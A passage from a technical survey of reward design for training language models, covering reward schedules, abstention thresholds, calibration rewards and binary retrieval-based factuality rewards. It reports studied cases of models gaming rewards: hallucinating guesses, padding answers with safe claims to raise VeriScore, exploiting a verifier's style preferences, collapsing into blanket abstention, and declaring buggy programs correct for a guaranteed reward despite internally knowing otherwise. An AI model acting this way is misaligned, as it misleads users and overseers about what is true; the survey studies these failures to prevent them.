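| Binary | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| Dense, then category-level, then binary | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

The smaller model produced no valid plans before training, and all five of its runs with the binary reward failed. The schedule avoided this failure but did worse than using the dense reward throughout. The schedule may have switched rewards too early, after only 100 steps. In longer runs, the 8B model kept improving with the dense reward and peaked at 56.4%. For the 32B model, the schedule had the highest average, but the differences between rewards were not statistically significant.

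*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar schedule on the same benchmark with smaller models. The schedule used the dense reward for two passes through the data, the category-level reward for two and the binary reward for one.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
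| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Category-level | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Binary | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Schedule | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from a staged reward and larger ones do better with a simple dense reward. The evidence for the benefit to small models is weak. The staged reward beat the next-best reward by 1.1 points for the 1.5B model and 1.7 for the 3B model, and with 1,000 test queries both leads are within one standard error. For the 7B model it trailed by 5.8 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. But Wu and colleagues give one result per setting, and the intervals in the *Planner-R1* experiments suggest that repeated runs could vary by this much.

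The schedule did not have a consistent effect on other tasks either. On seven question-answering tests that used a search tool, its average score was the highest of the four rewards for the 3B model (35.0%) and the lowest for the 1.5B model (16.9%).

The binary reward worked here even for a 1.5B model, although it failed completely for the 8B model of Zhu and colleagues. This is probably because Wu and colleagues first trained their models to imitate 1,198 successful examples, which served as a warm-up. A model that passes 6.9% of the time has at least one success in about 44% of groups of eight attempts, which is enough for a binary reward to work.

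### Changing the weights of several components

A schedule can also shift weight between goals. *ToolRL* (2025) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for using the right format and another for making the right call. It compared fixed weights with two ways of shifting weight from format to correctness, and measured accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

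| Model | Fixed weights | Abrupt change after 30 steps | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 38.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 50.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

The gradual change beat the abrupt one with all three models and beat fixed weights with two. *ToolRL* concludes that smooth transitions are better, but the two schedules also used different weights. In the abrupt schedule, the range of the correctness reward jumped from 2 to 12 times that of the format reward. In the gradual schedule, it rose from 1 to 3 times. The abrupt schedule may have done worse because it gave format too little weight, not because the change was sudden.

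Other methods set the weights automatically. *JudgePanel* (2026) learns them during training, because its format reward stops improving after about 50 steps while its other rewards keep rising. *SAW* (2026) gives more weight to components whose scores currently vary more relative to their average.

Such adjustments matter most when the algorithm standardises each reward component separately, as the method behind *JudgePanel* does. If seven of eight answers have the right format, the eighth gets a format advantage of −2.65, however small the format reward is. A skill the model has nearly mastered can therefore keep producing large updates unless its weight falls.

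### Habits that outlast the reward

A model can keep a behaviour after training stops rewarding it. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewarded a model for using image tools and then rewarded only correct answers. In the second stage, the model still made about three to five tool calls per problem, while a model trained only for accuracy made about one.

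In this case the habit was intended. But a binary reward treats all passing answers alike, so it does little to remove any habit that doesn't lower the pass rate. If the graded stage had taught the model to pad its answers with step words, as Sahoo's style component might, a later binary stage could leave that padding in place.

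## Guessing, abstaining and stating confidence

A pass/fail reward doesn't distinguish between failing answers. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can invent a date or admit that it doesn't know. In most training set-ups, a wrong date and an admission both earn 0, but an invented date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and earning 1.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error costs $c$ and "I don't know" earns $a$. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average. It therefore pays to answer when

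$$p-c(1-p)>a,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{a+c}{1+c}.$$

If errors and abstentions both earn 0, the threshold is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. If abstaining earns 0 and errors earn $-c$, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why models still state falsehoods after fine-tuning. Some errors start in pretraining, because facts such as obscure birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Fine-tuning could teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks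 that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade open-ended answers, and its grading instructions may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and the scoring would subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, makes their case again.

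This argument about incentives doesn't establish how strongly a pass/fail reward changes a real model. Li and Ng compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning model in each pair made more false statements. They attribute this to rewarding only the final answer. But in four of the pairs, the reasoning model had learned by imitating another model's long solutions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

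### Three values instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran a cleaner test by training the same models with two rewards. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued reward gave 0 for "I don't know" and was otherwise the same. The formula puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0% under the binary reward and 50% under the three-valued one.

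The binary reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so a GRPO group containing only these produces no update. If the group has at least one correct answer, the update makes abstaining less probable. Training with this reward can therefore only make abstaining rarer. Under the three-valued reward, abstaining becomes more probable when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and less probable when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

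The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, averaged over CRAG and three other benchmarks. The remaining responses are nearly all abstentions.

| Model | Before training, correct / wrong | Binary | Three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
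| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

Binary training nearly eliminated abstention. It produced the most correct answers, but in three of the four settings it also increased the number of wrong ones. With the three-valued reward, Llama with retrieved documents gave 7.8 percentage points fewer correct answers than with the binary reward and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. Correct answers therefore made up only about 21% of the net reduction in answers, well below the 50% at which answering would have scored as well as abstaining. In the other settings, this share was between 12% and 22%. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the three-valued model abstained 84.5% of the time, while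 the binary model was wrong nearly every time.

Wei and colleagues also varied the payment for abstaining, which moves the threshold. These results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Abstaining earns | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of correct answers by 6.1 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the answers lost were therefore correct, within the 50% to 75% that the formula predicts. The result of raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 fits the formula less well, since only 13% of the answers lost were correct, compared with a predicted 25% to 50%.

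Wei and colleagues conclude that the best reward for abstaining is 0. But they score the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the average three-valued reward when abstentions get 0. A user who minded errors more would prefer a different reward for abstaining, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) leaves that value for developers to tune.

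### One model for many thresholds

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains a model for one level of caution, but a doctor and a quiz player may want different levels from the same model. Describing the penalty in the prompt is rarely enough to set the right level. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tried this on 11 models with 1,273 medical questions and five penalty settings, and no model ever abstained. On harder science questions, GPT-4o abstained 4.9% of the time with no penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

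Training with a different threshold in each prompt also seemed to fail. With an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), the model's error rate hardly changed with the requested threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When a group contains only two distinct rewards, the division removes the size of the gap between them, and most groups in this training had only one or two distinct rewards.

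For example, suppose a group has seven abstentions and one answer. GRPO gives the answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. Updates from such groups therefore favour answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, although the threshold should be 90% when the penalty is 9. If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages with a penalty of 9 are +0.875 and −7.875, and the break-even point is 90% as intended.

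Without the division, prompts with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold $t$ approaches 100%. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards for a prompt by $(1-t)^b$, which does not change the threshold. They raise $b$ from 0 to 1 over the run, so the penalties start at full size and shrink later.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics and factual questions with thresholds of up to 90%. As the requested threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. ERT's results barely changed with the threshold. Restoring the division made the abstention rates almost identical across thresholds, which supports the explanation. Fixing $b$ at 1 from the start had the same effect even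 without the division, so the size of the penalties early in training also matters.

The model didn't always reach the requested accuracy. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts, its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the requested level.

### Paying for accurate confidence

A model can also give its best answer and state how likely that answer is to be right, leaving the decision about whether to trust it to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Let $z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward is

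$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

A correct answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one given with the same confidence receives −0.81. The squared term in the reward is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950 to grade predictions such as the chance of rain.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

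The second term disappears when the model states $q=p$, so stating confidence accurately is always best and earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

Rewarding accurate confidence alone wouldn't preserve that preference. With only the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, while a sincere answer given with an accurate confidence of 60% loses 0.24 on average. The reward of 1 for correctness is just large enough to prevent this. If the Brier penalty counted double, a sincere answer given with an accurate confidence of 30% would score −0.12 on average, still below the deliberate error's 0.

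#### Why a logarithmic penalty fails

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, meaning penalties that are lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Another is the logarithmic penalty, which costs $-\log q$ after a correct answer and $-\log(1-q)$ after a wrong one. With a reward of 1 for correctness and an accurate statement of confidence, the average reward is

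$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

At $p=0.5$ the average reward is about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to give one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness reduces this problem but can't remove it. Even with a reward of 5, replacing an answer that is certain to be wrong with one that has a 0.5% chance of being right would lower the average reward.

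This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and its slope is infinite at zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for any bounded proper scoring rule if the reward for correctness is large enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits boundedness with closing the loophole, but the Brier penalty is bounded and doesn't close it without a correctness reward.

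#### How RLCR relates to abstaining

RLCR is also an average over every possible threshold for abstaining, as He and colleagues prove. Suppose a separate rule withholds an answer whenever the stated confidence $q$ is below a threshold $t$. A released answer scores $1-t$ if right and $-t$ if wrong, and a withheld one scores 0. Adding up the scores over all thresholds gives

$$\int_0^q (z-t)\,dt = zq-\frac{q^2}{2}.$$

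This is half of the RLCR reward, which simplifies to $2zq-q^2$ because $z$ is either 0 or 1. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for users with very different tolerances for error, if something outside the model applies the threshold.

#### Accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They trained a second set of models on mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

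| Training | Accuracy, same kind of task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA and six others | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None, tested on mathematics and five others | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Pass/fail on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
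| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely lowered accuracy on the trained tasks and greatly reduced calibration error on both trained and unfamiliar tasks, although the error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at more than 0.2. Damani and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar tasks, the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers.

The pass/fail model's calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA equals the gap between its 63% accuracy and 100% confidence, so its stated confidence was evidently close to 100% for almost every answer. Its reward did not discourage this, because the researchers asked for its confidence only when testing it. Pass/fail training made calibration worse on the other tasks but improved it on the trained ones, because accuracy there rose towards the model's already high stated confidence.

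A model could achieve a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but that would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). On HotpotQA, the pass/fail model scored 0.50 and RLCR scored 0.69. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to judge the pass/fail model's answers scored 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67, but it required running a second large model.

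Part of the improvement came from having the model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the pass/fail model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

#### Later work on stated confidence

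In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) found weaker results with a Brier reward. They fixed the answers in advance and trained a model only to state how likely each answer was to be wrong, so their experiment doesn't test accuracy. They compared the Brier reward with a graded target. To calculate this target, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted the result into a probability of error.

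| Training | Calibration error, factual questions | Calibration error, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 32.2% |
| None, but reasoning before stating confidence | 34.2% | 22.3% |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Graded target | 7.2% | 3.2% |

Both rewards were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier reward's problem was the level of confidence, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have contributed to it. Suppose two responses give the same answer, one with 70% confidence and the other with 80%. The 80% response earns 0.05 more if the answer is right and 0.15 less if it is wrong, so it has the higher expected reward only when the true chance of being right exceeds 75%. In a group of these two responses, GRPO turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1, so the 80% response is favored on average whenever the true chance exceeds 50%. A graded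 target avoids this because the response closest to the target always has the highest reward. He and colleagues cite work by Bereket and Leskovec that found less overconfidence when GRPO omits the division.

Another limit is that the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to output, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If it never outputs 30%, no reward can reinforce that value. The RLCR model that He and colleagues tested stated its confidence only in multiples of 10%, so thresholds of 81% and 89% would accept the same answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes reading the confidence from the model with a differentiable measure instead of asking for it in words. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), DCPO trains the reasoning and the confidence statement separately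 because the updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict.

### A binary reward that pays for abstaining

Damani et al. and Kalai et al. blame binary scoring for overconfident guessing, but Chen et al. used a binary reward to reduce such guessing. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward gives a score of 1 to any answer that the retrieved documents don't contradict, including "I don't know", which makes no claim they could contradict.

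| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass/fail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL, three-valued | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Explicit 90% target | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| Retrieval-augmented, binary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The rewards in the top and bottom rows are both binary, but their thresholds are at opposite extremes. The number of values a reward can take matters less here than whether it scores an abstention like a correct answer or like a wrong one.

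Chen and colleagues compared their reward with VeriScore, a continuous factuality score that splits an answer into claims and calculates the share that retrieved documents support. They also trained a model on a judge's general rating of quality. The first two columns of figures give the share of false claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions, each averaged over two tests. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval.

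| Model and reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| General quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4% |
| Binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

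For the larger model, the binary reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3% in relative terms. The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% given in the paper's introduction is for the biography test alone. AlpacaEval scores fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. For the smaller model, they fell by only 3.3 points with VeriScore, possibly because those runs used a KL penalty three times as strong.

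The binary reward mostly removed false content. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so their results partly depend on that choice.

#### Why the continuous score did harm

A model can raise its VeriScore without correcting any errors. If 8 of 10 claims in an answer are supported, adding one safe but irrelevant fact raises the score from 0.80 to 0.82. Replacing risky details with vague generalities can also raise it. Chen and colleagues observed models doing both. With their binary reward, adding a fact doesn't raise the reward for an answer that contains an error.

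VeriScore also gives no credit for a true claim if the search fails to find support, while the binary reward penalises only contradictions. Chen and colleagues tested three other rewards that help to separate the effects of the differences between the two. The first scored an answer by the share of its claims that were not contradicted, and the model added correct but less relevant statements and its AlpacaEval score fell. The second kept the verifier that judges the whole answer but asked it for a rating from 0 to 10, and the model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. The third made VeriScore binary by passing every answer that scored above 0.5, and quality still suffered.

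A binary scale alone is therefore not enough to prevent the harm. With a pass mark of 0.5, an answer that contains errors can still pass if it also contains enough safe claims. The successful reward combined a binary scale with a strict test of the whole answer.

Of these rewards, the general quality rating is the most similar to a human preference score, and training on it increased the rate of false claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on its ten-point scale. A developer who relies on preferences may therefore need a separate fact check to discourage confident guessing.

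### What stops a model from always abstaining

The model that Chen and colleagues trained abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% of questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It answered the others even though a model can get a perfect score by always saying "I don't know" when abstaining earns full reward. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was the same as before training, so it had not forgotten what it knew.

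The KL penalty partly explains this, because the best policy keeps correct answers and abstentions in the same proportion as the reference model. If the reference model is right 60% of the time and abstains 2% of the time on an easy question, then with the errors removed the policy would be right 97% of the time and abstain 3% of the time. On a hard question, where the reference model is right 1% of the time and abstains 9% of the time, the policy would abstain 90% of the time. This produces sensible behaviour only if the reference model already abstains more often, relative to its correct answers, on questions it can't answer.

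GRPO also does not train the policy to replace correct answers with abstentions, because all responses in a group that contains only these two get the same reward. Abstentions become more likely only through groups that contain errors. But equal rewards also give the model no incentive to start answering a question it has learned to avoid, even if it could now answer correctly. The three-valued reward provides this incentive by scoring a correct answer above an abstention.

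The training prompts probably helped as well. Chen and colleagues used real user requests whose answers contain facts, and a model rarely answers a request for a long explanation with just "I don't know". In long answers, the equivalent of abstaining is to say very little, and their model did drift towards short, empty replies when the KL penalty was too weak. A slightly lower reward for abstaining would be a more direct safeguard. If that reward were 0.8, the threshold for answering would be 80% instead of 100%.

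#### Collapse into abstention

A model can learn to stop answering even when a correct answer earns more than abstaining. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Before this training, the model was right on 70% of the training problems it answered. With a penalty of about 9, answering earns more than abstaining on average only if the model has more than a 90% chance of being right. Both training runs with this penalty ended with the model answering almost nothing. It could surely have solved some of these school problems more than 90% of the time, so answering those would have earned more than abstaining.

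The threshold formula applies to each question separately, but training changes the model's answers to many questions at once. Because the model uses the same phrase, "I don't know", for every question, learning to say it on hard problems can easily carry over to easy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov found in a logic task that an update on one problem initially moved the model's verdict on the others almost as much. The training runs by He and colleagues used thresholds of up to 90% and didn't collapse into constant abstention, perhaps because many of their prompts had low thresholds that kept the model answering.

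With a penalty of about 3, the threshold is 75%, still above the model's initial accuracy, but the one run at this setting kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the outcome as a race: the model's accuracy must rise past the threshold before it stops answering. They tested this on the logic task by replacing the checker with random rewards whose average initially matched the checker's, so that improving did not increase the reward. Below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with the checker did not. They didn't run this control for abstention.

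The safe response can also be a definite answer that guarantees a reward. In one set of code experiments, the model either declared a program correct, which brought a fixed reward without any check, or called it buggy and supplied an input on which it failed. If the reward for a working example was too low, the model learned to call buggy programs correct. In a logic task with the same structure, models that had collapsed to the safe answer still represented the truth internally. A simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before reinforcement learning still separated the two kinds of problem almost perfectly afterwards.

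Their remedy is to give a high reward for checked answers until the model becomes good at them, and only then to lower it. On the harder version of the logic task, models trained this way still gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time, while models trained with the low reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. Setting the reward too high caused the opposite error in the code experiments, where both models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.
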